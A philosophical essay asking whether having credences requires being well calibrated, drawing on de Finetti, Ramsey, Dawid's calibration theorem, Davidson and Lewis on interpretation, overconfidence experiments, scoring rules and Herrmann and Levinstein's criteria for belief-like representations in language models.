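De Finetti also started from what people do. He wrote in *On the Probability Concept* (1933) that everyone makes conjectures and relies on the probability of those conjectures to reason and to control their actions. But he gave frequency a smaller role than Ramsey did. Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti took probabilities to be subjective, coherent degrees of expectation and held that no objective interpretation of probability makes sense.

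The requirement of coherence comes from a rule about bets, which Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, sets out in a paper of 1982. Let *A* be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person whose probability for the event is π regards as fair a bet that returns *c*(*A* − π), where someone else chooses the stake *c*. Now take a person who gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. With a stake of 1 on each, the two bets together return

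$$(A-0.7)+\big((1-A)-0.5\big)=-0.2$$

She loses 0.2 whatever the weather, and a coherent person never regards such a combination as fair. Apart from requiring coherence, de Finetti permitted any set of opinions. Angelini (2016) explains that, on this view, the mathematics is meant to identify the formally admissible opinions, not to address whether someone might have other reasons to think one of them more right than another.

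Coherence permits some very strange opinions. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagines a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person's opinions are coherent, though Kadane expects the weather to prove them wrong soon. Ramsey could criticise the person's habit of forming opinions and de Finetti could only disagree with the opinions, but both would say that the person had degrees of belief.

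One could object that Ramsey's account covers only the effects of a belief. Perhaps a mental state must also respond to evidence to count as a credence, so that someone whose expectation of rain was unaffected by clouds, forecasts or wet pavements would not have a credence about rain. Defenders of the standard view can accept this, because people can respond to evidence too strongly. The Americans who judged a state's graduation rate from a vivid impression of its universities were using evidence, but were still far too sure.

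### False thoughts about probability

The same conclusion follows more directly if credences are thoughts about probability, as Lennertz argues. People often have false thoughts, so a person can have a false credence.

Lennertz proposes that when Amy is 50% confident that her package has arrived, she is thinking about evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. She can't be thinking that the physical chance of its arrival is 50%, because she knows it has either arrived or not. Nor does she need to have any record of similar deliveries in mind. If her evidence in fact supports the arrival to a degree of 90%, she still has the thought, but it is false.

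The proposal also explains why incoherent credences are both wrong and possible. Someone who is 75% confident of rain and 75% confident of no rain has two thoughts that can't both be true, if evidential support obeys the rules of probability. That is a mistake, but people often have inconsistent thoughts. The Konstanz students, who expected fewer correct answers than their confidence in the individual answers implied, may have made this kind of mistake.

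Someone can have true thoughts about evidential probability and still be poorly calibrated. The woman who judges German cities by their football teams is as confident as her evidence warrants. If credences are thoughts about evidence, hers are true, but she is far too confident on the questions the quiz writer selected. Another person could misjudge the evidence on every question and still be well calibrated by luck. So on Lennertz's view, calibration is only a rough guide to whether someone's credences are true, which makes it an even less plausible condition of having them.

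The view has well-known difficulties. Lennertz discusses a case from Konek in which a mathematician tells Amy that her package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Amy knows that her evidence settles whether the package arrived, but she can't work out the answer. It seems reasonable for her to be about 50% confident, yet she knows that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. Lennertz replies that Amy can *accept* that the probability is 50%, which means relying on it in deciding what to do without being committed to its truth. This weakens the comparison with false belief, since accepting something isn't the same as believing it. If the reply fails, the main alternative is that credences are basic states of mind in their own right, and nothing in that idea requires them to be well calibrated either.

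### Betting on mistaken odds

Ramsey's account suggests testing whether overconfident people act on their confidence when it could cost them money. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran such a test in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), which includes the experiment on causes of death that *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes.

In that experiment, when people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right, they were right only 73% of the time, rather than the roughly 99% those odds imply. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right on only 85% to 90% of the questions. The researchers gave another group a twenty-minute lecture on odds and probability to make sure that participants understood the numbers, but this group still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 where their accuracy justified only about 4 to 1.

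The researchers then turned the odds into a game, using only the answers to which a participant had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. She would pay a dollar for each of these answers that was wrong. For each one, right or wrong, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and two red ones, and pay her a dollar if it was red. A red chip comes up once in 51 draws on average, which is also how often an answer given at 50 to 1 should be wrong. A participant with accurate odds would therefore break even or come out ahead.

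Of 42 participants, 39 said they were willing to gamble, and together they would have lost more than $140. In a further experiment the researchers offered the game for real money, and 13 of 19 participants agreed to play. They had been wrong on 12% of the relevant answers, although their own odds implied no more than 2%. Each of them lost between $1 and $11, but the researchers did not collect the money.

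To see why these people played, take someone whose confidence in each answer is *c*. She expects to gain, per answer,

$$\frac{2}{102}-(1-c)$$

dollars. At odds of 1,000 to 1 she expects to gain nearly two cents, so she has a reason to play. If she had been only 88% confident, which was the actual share of correct answers, she would have expected to lose about ten cents and should have refused. Her mistaken confidence explains why she agreed to the game, and her actual accuracy explains why she lost. Replacing her credences with the accurate frequencies would give the wrong prediction of her choice.

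These bets are good evidence that many participants had high and mistaken credences, but weak evidence that these credences matched the exact odds they had given. The stakes were small, and some people may have played for fun or to please the experimenter. Six participants refused to play for real money, perhaps because they disliked gambling, as Ramsey warned some people do, or because they were less sure than their odds implied. To agree to play, a participant only had to expect to be wrong less than once in 51 answers, so a person who had said a million to one might have been acting on a credence of 0.99.

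### Changing the quiz and training the person

The hard-easy effect provides another argument. The same woman can be overconfident on a hard quiz, calibrated on a medium one and underconfident on an easy one. If credence required good calibration, she would have credences only during the medium quiz. But in all three she reads the questions, recalls what she can and decides how sure to be. The argument works whether the hard-easy effect is a real bias or, as Juslin and colleagues argue, largely a product of the scale, because it requires only that her calibration change while she forms opinions in the same way.

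A person's calibration also depends on which questions are selected. The woman with the football cue is calibrated on all 100 pairs of cities but badly overconfident on the quiz writer's 20. He could choose those 20 the day after she answered all 100, and his choice can't change whether she had credences when she answered.

A defender of the calibration requirement could reply that a person must be calibrated over everything she has an opinion about, or over the kinds of question from which she learned her cues, rather than on a quiz. This reply deals with the quiz writer, since he can't change the larger set, but not with the doctors who greatly overestimated the risk of pneumonia in their own patients. It would be odd to conclude that those doctors had no degree of confidence in the diagnosis.

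The effects of training support a similar conclusion. The more natural explanation of them is that the people whom Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained learned that they had been too sure, and became less so. If credence required good calibration, these people would have had no credences until they saw their first results. Even if they learned only to report lower numbers, training didn't create their credences, because it left them unchanged.

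Training can sometimes create an ability. A beginner who assigns probabilities to chess positions at random may have no real opinion about them until she has seen many games. But people in calibration experiments are not usually in her position, because even without training they tend to be right more often when they are surer. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites studies in which expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. This is only a correlation, and people with good judgment may be more likely to stay in those jobs. Even so, nobody thinks a bridge player's estimates must be accurate before she can have any idea how likely she is to make her contract.

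We also have a practical reason to distinguish having credences from being calibrated. Dawid mentions a common suggestion for using a badly calibrated forecaster: if it rains on 20% of the days for which he says 30%, treat his "30%" as 20%. The correction works only if the listener can learn something about the weather from his number that she wouldn't otherwise know. Anyone who uses it assumes that he has a usable opinion which is off by a predictable amount.

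### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A coherent person can be nearly certain of being calibrated over many claims if she treats them as independent. A weather forecaster can't reasonably treat days as independent, because wet days tend to follow wet days. Dawid proved that a forecaster who gets feedback doesn't need to assume independence.

In Dawid's set-up, a forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, learns whether it rained, gives a probability for the day after, and so on without end. Write $Y_i=1$ if it rains on day *i* and $Y_i=0$ if it doesn't, and let $\tilde Y_i$ be the forecast for that day. A critic then selects days on which to check the forecasts, for example all the days with a forecast near 30%. Let $\xi_i$ be 1 for the days he selects and 0 for the others. After *k* days he has selected $\nu_k$ of them, and he compares the share of those days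 on which it rained with the average forecast:

$$p_k=\frac{1}{\nu_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\xi_iY_i,\qquad \pi_k=\frac{1}{\nu_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\xi_i\tilde Y_i$$

The theorem is that the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that $p_k-\pi_k$ shrinks to zero if the critic goes on selecting days for ever. It holds under these conditions:

- The forecaster has a single coherent set of probabilities covering every course that events could take, and each forecast is his probability given everything he has learned so far.
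- He learns the outcome for each day before he forecasts the next, and forgets nothing.
- The critic decides whether to include a day before its weather is known, since otherwise he could simply pick the dry ones.

This is because the forecaster expects each day's error, $Y_i-\tilde Y_i$, to be zero on average whatever has happened before. If he thought rain was more likely than he had forecast, he would already have raised the forecast. He therefore expects his errors to cancel out over time. According to his own probabilities, the standard deviation of his average error over *n* selected days is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, which is 5 percentage points over 100 days and half a point over 10,000.

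Someone can have this certainty and still be badly wrong. A man who treats each day as an independent event with a 90% chance of rain is coherent, even if he lives where it rains on 30% of days. He thinks one day's weather carries no information about another's, so after 700 dry days in 1,000 he still forecasts a 90% chance of rain. He also remains certain that it will rain on 90% of days in the long run. If it keeps raining on 30% of days, he will always be overconfident about rain by 60 percentage points.

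Dawid found this consequence of his theorem disturbing. He described a forecaster who each day names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and then finds that the maximum was higher on 80% of the days. Over 100 days, the forecaster would have given such a result a probability of less than one in a billion. Yet if he corrects his forecasts because of this record, he departs from the coherent probabilities he started with. Dawid thought no sensible person would be so sure of his own calibration, and said the theorem had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal requirement.

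Kadane responded that nobody could be Dawid's forecaster. Such a person would have to anticipate all the evidence he might ever receive, including scientific theories that no one has yet thought of, and decide in advance how he would respond to each piece. If he had done this, he would already have taken the possibility of a bad record into account and would have no reason to change his plan when it occurred. Real people haven't done this, so they can reasonably revise their opinions when they see how often they have been wrong.

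Dawid ended by asking whether any coherent set of probabilities could correct itself well enough to be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed that none could. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, illustrates the difficulty with a case in which it snows on exactly those days for which the forecaster gives snow a chance below 50%. No forecasting method can be calibrated in this case, even if the only test is to check the days with forecasts below 50% separately from the days with forecasts of 50% or more.

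Belot then proves that every forecasting method fails this test for "typical" sequences of weather. He explains the term with a game in which two players take turns adding as many days as they like to a record of snowy and snowless days. One player tries to make the forecaster calibrated, and the other tries to prevent it and can always win. The word "typical" is slightly misleading, because sequences that are typical in this sense need not be probable, and real forecasters do well with rain. Still, if having credences required being calibrated whatever happens, even a perfectly coherent reasoner would have none. A requirement only to *expect* calibration would be much easier to satisfy, but the man who says 90% every day would also meet it.

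### Possible cases and actual people

The claim that credence requires good calibration is about every possible believer, so one clear case of a badly calibrated believer refutes it. The man who expects rain looks like such a case. He carries an umbrella every day, would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rained, and is surprised whenever the sun comes out. If he could exist, the claim is false, and we don't need a psychology experiment to show that.

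But a critic can easily dispute an imagined case by saying that the story simply assumes the man is 90% confident of rain, and that someone who still expects rain after 700 dry days isn't expressing an opinion about the weather at all. This is harder to say about the participants in the 1977 experiments. They exist, so believers like them are possible. We explain what they do by how sure they are of things before anyone gives them a quiz, and the quiz doesn't remove our reasons for doing so. They also change their minds when they get new evidence, which the imagined man never does about the chance of rain.

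The human data also count against a weaker version of the calibration requirement, on which credences are well calibrated in normal believers under normal conditions, much as hearts pump blood although some hearts fail. Widespread overconfidence threatens this claim in a way that a single imagined eccentric does not, because the overconfident people are ordinary adults and, in the case of the doctors, professionals at work. The best reply is to define normal conditions as those with regular feedback, in which weather forecasters are well calibrated. But people get little feedback on many of their opinions, including most of those about history, other people's motives and the distant future. This definition would make those opinions abnormal cases of credence, and there seems to be no reason to accept that except to save the requirement.

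## The view that credences must have some connection with the truth

Someone who denies that credence requires good calibration can still doubt that confidence with no link to the facts would be a credence at all. If a person's confidence that it will rain varied at random, regardless of the sky or the forecast, it would hardly be confidence about rain. Philosophers who take this doubt seriously usually begin by asking how we could work out what another person believes.

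### Charity

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that we could attribute complex beliefs to a speaker without being able to translate his words. This creates a problem for an interpreter of an unknown language, who can't tell what a speaker's words mean without knowing what he believes, or vice versa.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together, and that in the simplest cases they are about the things that cause them and are therefore largely true. If the speaker keeps making the same sound when a rabbit runs past, the interpreter guesses that the sound is about rabbits, then checks her guess against the other things he says and does. If she assumed instead that he was usually wrong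 about what was in front of him, the sound could just as well be about horses or snow. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, says that any interpreter who succeeds by this method has to conclude that the speaker's beliefs are largely true.

This leaves room for a lot of error. Someone who wrongly says that New York is further north than Rome still knows that both are cities, that they are far apart and that one of them is in Italy. A quiz contains only questions that people might get wrong, so someone can score badly on it and still have a huge number of true beliefs that it doesn't test. Davidson's argument is also about what people hold true, and it doesn't establish how often someone should be right when she is 90% sure.

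There are two well-known objections. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if charity were built into interpretation, we could not even raise the traditional worry that we are wrong about the whole external world, which he finds absurd. Lepore treats the same consequence as a success, because it rules out global scepticism. Thagard and Nisbett, in *Rationality and Charity*, object that strong principles of charity make it harder to understand what people do and to help them do better. They prefer a moderate principle that allows for irrationality when the evidence supports it. This seems the right choice for studying overconfidence, since a sufficiently charitable psychologist could explain away every finding of poor calibration by deciding that the participants meant something else by "90%".

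### Errors that make sense

David Lewis, in his version of charity, pays more attention to why people go wrong. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks what makes it true that Karl has his beliefs and desires. Lewis treats both as matters of degree, so his answer applies directly to credences.

One of his principles is that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is that we should attribute to Karl the beliefs he ought to have, given his evidence. If Karl's life has given him misleading evidence, we should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. So Karl has to share roughly our way of getting from evidence to beliefs, but he can still disagree with us about a great deal.

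We need a principle about evidence because behaviour leaves too much open. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. If *p* is her credence that it will rain, the expected value of an action to her is

$$p\,u_{\text{rain}}+(1-p)\,u_{\text{dry}}$$

where the two *u*'s are the action's value to her in each kind of weather. Now swap *p* with 1 − *p*, and for every action swap the two values. Each total stays the same, so her choices do too. Her behaviour therefore fits the hypothesis that she is 90% confident of rain and hates getting wet. It fits equally well the hypothesis that she is 90% confident of dry weather, hates being without an umbrella when it is dry, and loves being without one in a downpour.

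Nobody would take the second hypothesis seriously. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, which draws on Lewis's later papers and letters, explains that Lewis broke ties like this one by appealing to common-sense limits on what people can want and believe. Lewis's example of a desire beyond those limits was a basic craving for a saucer of mud. The woman's evidence also helps, because if she has just seen black clouds and heard a bad forecast, she would normally expect rain.

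Elliott also corrects a common misreading, that Lewis wants us to give Karl whatever beliefs make him look as rational as possible. Lewis asked only for "near-enough rationality", the imperfect kind we ordinarily expect of each other. Karl's reactions to evidence he never receives also count. He may qualify as fearing clowns because he would run from someone with a red nose and silly shoes, even if he never meets one.

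### Prediction, function and malfunction

According to Daniel Dennett's interpretationism, something has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by working out what it ought to believe given its surroundings, what it ought to want given its needs, and what it would sensibly do as a result. This method connects beliefs with the truth, because we normally expect people to have noticed what is in front of them. But since the aim is prediction, we should limit how charitable we are. An interpreter who assumed that everyone was well calibrated would have wrongly expected most participants in the 1977 experiments to refuse the gamble.

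Other philosophers think a state is a belief because of its function. Ruth Millikan, the best known of them, explains biological functions by their history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive. Something can have a function it seldom performs, as most sperm never reach an egg. On this account, a state whose function is to match the facts could still be a belief when it doesn't match them.

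Lewis also allowed for malfunction, but less of it. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he describes a defective calculator of a mass-produced model. In normal calculators of that model, a certain physical state is the state of having a particular ten-digit number in register 17. The defective one can be in that state even though the state no longer has its usual causes and effects. Lewis says that the number is still in register 17, because of what the state does in other calculators of that model. In the same way, Karl might have a belief because he is in a state that plays the right role in most people, though not in him. Lewis insists that such failures must be exceptional.

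Since miscalibration on hard questions is common, Lewis's account implies that good calibration can't be part of what makes a human state a credence, unless people have no credences. On Millikan's account, credences could have the function of being calibrated even if most people's aren't. It is hard to tell whether they have this function. If some overconfidence helped our ancestors win fights or attract mates, the mechanism that produces our credences might be working as it did for them when it makes us too sure. But even if calibration is the function, a person can have credences that aren't calibrated.

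### What Herrmann and Levinstein ask of a language model

Language models make these questions practical, because researchers can look inside them for something that works like belief. Some critics doubt that there is anything to find, on the grounds that a model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of a system's training with how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured reproduction, and people came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models do the same, and propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like.

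- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things that the model should know.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic or the rules of probability, and it doesn't change with the wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same credence as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: it affects what the model writes in the way a belief should. Suppose researchers alter the model's internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain. That would be evidence of use.

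Herrmann and Levinstein want all four because accuracy is easy to achieve by accident. In earlier work, they examined small networks that other researchers had trained to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. The networks were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", were added. The networks had apparently learned to detect something that correlates with truth only in simple sentences.

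For credences, the accuracy criterion requires a good score under a strictly proper scoring rule, under which someone expects to do best by stating her actual credence. One example is the Brier score, which averages a penalty of $(1-c)^2$ for each credence *c* in a true claim and $c^2$ for each credence *c* in a false one, so lower is better. Calibration appears only in a footnote, as a possible additional requirement. Researchers could test for it with claims that the model couldn't know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

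Still, the scoring rule rewards calibration indirectly. If we group claims by credence, and write $w_k$ for a group's share of all the claims, $c_k$ for its credence and $t_k$ for the share of it that is true, the Brier score is

$$\sum_k w_k\,(c_k-t_k)^2+\sum_k w_k\,t_k(1-t_k)$$

The left-hand sum measures miscalibration, and the right-hand sum falls as the credences better separate true claims from false ones. Suppose 100 claims have been settled and half of them are true. A model that gives every true claim 0.7 and every false one 0.3 is miscalibrated by 30 percentage points at both credences, but its score is 0.09. A model that gives every claim 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, which is much worse.

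So good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to meet the accuracy criterion. The criterion still limits miscalibration, because the expected calibration error cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score. With a Brier score of 0.09, for example, the error can be at most 0.30. But Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for accuracy. They ask for reasonable accuracy, and only on well-settled questions that the model should be able to answer.

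They also considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones. They find this philosophically defensible but less useful, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the good text on the internet should believe, and because true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. Reasonableness might be the better test, they think, for models trained on specially selected or artificial text. They therefore treat accuracy as a practical guide to finding beliefs in ordinary models and don't claim that every possible believer must have accurate beliefs.

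### Three people and four conditions

Someone might place any of four conditions on credences: good calibration, rough calibration, discrimination and responsiveness to evidence. We can compare these conditions using three people as test cases.

The overconfident woman answered 100 questions. She was right 60% of the time when she was 60% confident, and 70% of the time when she was 90% confident.

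The contrary man is right less often when he is more confident. He also gives half of his answers with 60% confidence and half with 90%, but he is right on 70% of the first group and only 30% of the second.

The misled student grew up with an atlas and an almanac that a prankster had printed for her, with the figures altered throughout. She compares the books with each other, learns which cues go with large cities and is as confident as her evidence warrants. She gets exactly the same results as the contrary man on the same quiz.

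| Condition | Overconfident woman | Contrary man | Misled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of at most 5 points | No (10) | No (35) | No (35) |
| Calibration error of at most 15 points | Yes | No | No |
| More confident when right | Yes, slightly | No | No |
| Responds to evidence | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

If credence requires good calibration, none of the three has credences, and neither do most other people. If it requires only rough calibration, the woman has them, but only because the limit is 15 points rather than 8, and nothing about credence seems to make one limit more appropriate than the other. Anyone who writes "65%" beside every answer and happens to get about 65% right would also meet the rough requirement.

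Discrimination is more promising, since it requires confidence to vary with the truth. But like calibration, it depends on which questions a quiz writer picks, so the condition would have to cover a large part of what a person has opinions about. Even then, the student fails it for geography as a whole. Yet she plainly has opinions about the subject, since she reasons from her evidence, uses it to plan journeys and would be astonished to learn the truth.

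Herrmann and Levinstein similarly point out that we could trick models into terrible beliefs by controlling the text they are given. Davidson would add that the student is right about many other things, such as what is printed on the page in front of her, so her mind is not wholly cut off from the truth. She still shows that someone can be wrong about an entire subject and have credences about it.

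What the student keeps is her responsiveness to evidence. To see how this relates to accuracy, take a traveller who is undecided between two roads and asks a passer-by whom she believes to be right 80% of the time. Whichever road he names, her credence in it rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If he really is right 80% of the time, her average credence in the correct road after asking him is

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

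If he is a joker who names the wrong road 80% of the time, it is

$$0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2=0.32$$

She treats his answer the same way in both cases, but it makes her more confident in the right road if he is honest and less confident in it if he is joking. Responsiveness to evidence therefore connects credences with the truth indirectly, since the connection depends on being in surroundings where the evidence is usually a good guide.

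We can't tell from the contrary man's scores whether he is responsive, because they are the same as the student's. We would have to show him a genuine census. If he changes his mind, he was misinformed, as she was. If evidence for a claim always makes him say that he is *less* sure of it, he may have confused the words, like a foreigner who thinks "unlikely" means "likely". But if he also bets heavily on the claims that his evidence counts against, we have to attribute to him either bizarre beliefs or a bizarre wish to lose money. Lewis accepted that when no interpretation fits well, there may be no single fact about what a person believes, and this looks like such a case.

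Elliott sets out the standard of responsiveness to evidence that Lewis had in mind. A person in a state that includes credences *P* would, after receiving evidence *e*, act roughly as someone with credences $P(\cdot\mid e)$ should, where $P(\cdot\mid e)$ is *P* revised in the light of *e*. The standard is only rough because Lewis expected people to take shortcuts. The man who gives rain a 90% chance every day, however many dry days he has seen, does badly by this standard. But he stops expecting rain that day once he sees a clear sky at midnight, so his confidence responds to some evidence. The man whose confidence changes at random does far worse, because nothing he sees affects it.

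Some beliefs don't respond to evidence even this much. A person with a delusion may hold on to it whatever evidence he sees. If Lewis is right about the calculator, the person's state can still be a belief, so long as the same kind of state responds to evidence in most people. The condition therefore applies to how confidence generally works, and allows exceptions.

### The problem of scale

Responsiveness and discrimination share a weakness, since neither determines the numerical value of a credence. Suppose a man uses three levels of confidence equally often, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and is right at exactly those rates. Now suppose the three numbers were 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 instead, with the same answers. The order of his answers by confidence would be the same, so a randomly chosen right answer would be just as likely to have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Discrimination in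 this sense wouldn't change, but he would go from perfect calibration to overconfidence of about 11 points. If we know only the order of his confidence levels, we can't tell which set of numbers gives his credences, or whether he is overconfident at all.

A very charitable interpreter might choose whichever numbers make him calibrated. But that would make overconfidence impossible by definition.

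Bets are a better guide. Offer the man a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if his middling answer is right. If his credence is 0.75 he should refuse, and if it is 0.9 he should buy. Herrmann and Levinstein describe another method, in which he announces a number *x* and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. With a credence of *c*, he expects to receive

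$$1-c(1-c)-(x-c)^2$$

which is highest when *x* = *c*. A man with a credence of 0.75 who announces 0.9 expects this to cost him about two cents. Both methods assume that he wants the money and doesn't mind gambling, which was Ramsey's worry about bets. Herrmann and Levinstein think that they fail for language models, which can't be paid and may not care.

Coherence can fix the numbers even when no money is involved. Suppose that four horses are running, and the man gives A a credence of 0.6, B and C 0.15 each, and D 0.1. His credence is then 0.75 that A or B will win, and 0.9 that A, B or C will. If we raise these numbers as before, A gets 0.7, "A or B" gets 0.9 and "A, B or C" gets 0.99. By the rules of probability, B must now have 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and C only 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09. The higher numbers keep the order of the claims on the original list, but they rank B above C, although the man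 was equally confident in both. If he has coherent opinions about enough related claims, the order in which he ranks them leaves very little choice about the numbers.

Real people's opinions fit together only loosely, so this method gives approximate answers. Elliott argues similarly that the theorems that derive a single set of credences from a person's preferences generally need unrealistic assumptions, without which several sets may fit. Davidson compared the choice among such sets to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which makes no difference to the temperature. But the choice between 0.75 and 0.9 does make a difference, because the man would pay 80 cents for the ticket if his credence were 0.9 but not if it were 0.75. His credence can easily be closer to 0.9 than to 0.75 even if there is no fact about whether it is 0.90 or 0.91.

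### Whether overconfident people qualify

The weakest condition that survives is that a person's confidence should generally respond to evidence in roughly the right direction, or be of a kind that does so in most people, and should help guide her actions. The second requirement comes from Ramsey, and the way her confidence guides her actions determines roughly how strong it is. The condition doesn't require any particular degree of accuracy, although someone who meets it in ordinary surroundings will usually be right more often when she is more confident.

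Overconfident people easily meet the requirement that credences have some connection with the truth. The students in Moore and Healy's study revised their predictions after taking a quiz, and the people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained corrected themselves after one round of feedback.

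## The view that the numbers people report are not their credences

If a woman says she is 90% sure of each of her answers and gets 75% of them right, this shows that her credences are too high only if she really had a credence of 0.9 in each answer. Psychologists know only the numbers she reported and have to infer her credences from them. Some critics of the overconfidence studies think her credences may be sound but reported inaccurately. Others think she had no exact credence to report.

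### Random error in reports

Research on probability judgments had produced two findings that seemed to contradict each other. People's estimates tend to be too cautious when researchers compare them with an event's known probability, but people tend to look overconfident when researchers group answers by stated confidence and count how many were right. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found both patterns in the same data, depending on the method of analysis. They explained this with a model in which people have true judgments but random error changes the numbers they report.

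Suppose a woman answers 100 questions. Her credence in her answer is 0.6 on half of them and 0.9 on the other half, and she is perfectly calibrated. But in one report out of five, she gives the other number by mistake.

| Her report | Answers with credence 0.6 | Answers with credence 0.9 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 10 | 66% |
| 90% | 10 | 40 | 84% |

Her reports of 90% look overconfident by six points, because a fifth of them belong to answers she was only 60% sure of. Her reports of 60% look underconfident by the same amount. If we sort the answers by her credence instead, she looks underconfident on the answers she is 90% sure of, because she is right 90% of the time but her reports average 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. Her credences are well calibrated and are the same in both analyses.

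Random error therefore explains why people who say they are certain are sometimes wrong, and why people who say they are guessing do better than chance. It has the most effect at the ends of the scale, because an error in reporting 100% can only lower the number. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model with this kind of error to almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory. Its predictions were typically about three points away from people's actual accuracy at each level of confidence.

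But slips in both directions cancel out in the average. The woman's reports average 75% and she gets 75% right. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, argue that average confidence minus accuracy is the proper test because it is the same however the researcher sorts the answers. In their experiment, 39 people read short personality profiles of Stanford students and predicted how those students had answered questions about themselves, such as whether they enjoyed gambling. Average confidence was 72.1%, but only 59.6% of the predictions were right.

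The test isn't quite as clean as this suggests, because on a scale that starts at 50%, random error does raise the average on hard questions. But it would take a great deal of error to produce a gap of 12.5 points. Suppose that some of the reports were honest and averaged 59.6%, while the rest were picked at random from the whole scale and so averaged 75%. The share of random picks would have to be

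$$\frac{72.1-59.6}{75-59.6}\approx 81\%$$

With that much noise, stated confidence would say very little about accuracy, but Brenner and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with it.

Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), two of whom helped develop the random-error account, reached a similar conclusion. They developed a test of whether overconfidence in a set of data exceeds what random error would produce if people's true judgments were perfectly calibrated. In a new study, they found clear overconfidence beyond that level. Harvey (1997) objects that people who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use the word "overconfidence" for something other than what psychologists had set out to explain.

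The random-error account also assumes that the true judgments are calibrated, and we can't confirm this from the reports. A second woman might always report her credences of 0.6 and 0.9 accurately and be right 66% and 84% of the time. Her results would be the same as the first woman's, but her credences would be miscalibrated.

Random error can also arise before the report, in the credence itself. If someone means to say 60% but says 90%, her credence is unaffected. But if a vivid memory briefly makes her feel 90% sure of something she would normally think 60% likely, she probably has a credence of 0.9 for that moment, and it is too high. Only reporting errors help defend the claim that people's credences are well calibrated.

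### The price test

People might also systematically overstate their confidence. Someone who says "90%" may just mean that she is fairly sure, or may want to seem knowledgeable. Brenner and colleagues reply that researchers explicitly tell participants to use the scale so that 70% of the answers they mark 70% are right. Participants whose numbers don't match their accuracy are at least failing to follow this instruction. But someone who blames the reports would expect them to fail at this.

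We can distinguish the two explanations by offering the woman a ticket that pays a dollar if her answer is right. If she wants money and has no aversion to risk, she will buy the ticket at any price below her credence in dollars. With a credence of 0.9, for example, she would buy it for 85 cents because she would expect to gain 5 cents. So if she says 90% but will pay at most 75 cents, her credence is 0.75 and her report is inflated.

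Here are three people who all say 90% and are all right 75% of the time.

| Most she will pay | Her credence | Her mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 75 cents | 0.75 | She overstates her confidence |
| 82 cents | 0.82 | She is too confident and overstates it |
| 90 cents | 0.90 | She is too confident |

A calibration study would give all three the same score. Only the first has calibrated credences, so only the first fits the view that the fault lies entirely in the reports. In the 1977 betting study, most participants agreed to gamble on answers they had rated too highly, which makes them more like the other two.

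The assumption about risk is essential, because a woman with a credence of 0.9 might refuse to pay more than 75 cents because she hates losing money. Researchers can avoid this problem by not asking for a price and instead offering to swap the ticket on her answer for a lottery ticket that also pays a dollar. If she would accept a lottery ticket with an 80% chance of winning, her credence is at most 0.8, however she feels about risk, because the prizes are the same.

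### Paying people for honest numbers

Experimenters can turn this swap into a rule for paying people. Under the matching-probability rule, a participant names the lowest chance of winning she would accept in a lottery with the same prize in exchange for her ticket. A computer then draws a chance *q* at random. If *q* is below her number, she keeps her ticket, and if it is above, she swaps it for a lottery ticket that wins with probability *q*.

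Suppose her credence is *c* but she names a higher number *r*. This makes a difference only if *q* falls between the two, when she keeps a ticket that she expects to win with probability *c* although she could have had the better chance *q*. If every *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, exaggerating costs her, on average, this fraction of the prize:

$$\int_c^r (q-c)\,dq=\frac{(r-c)^2}{2}$$

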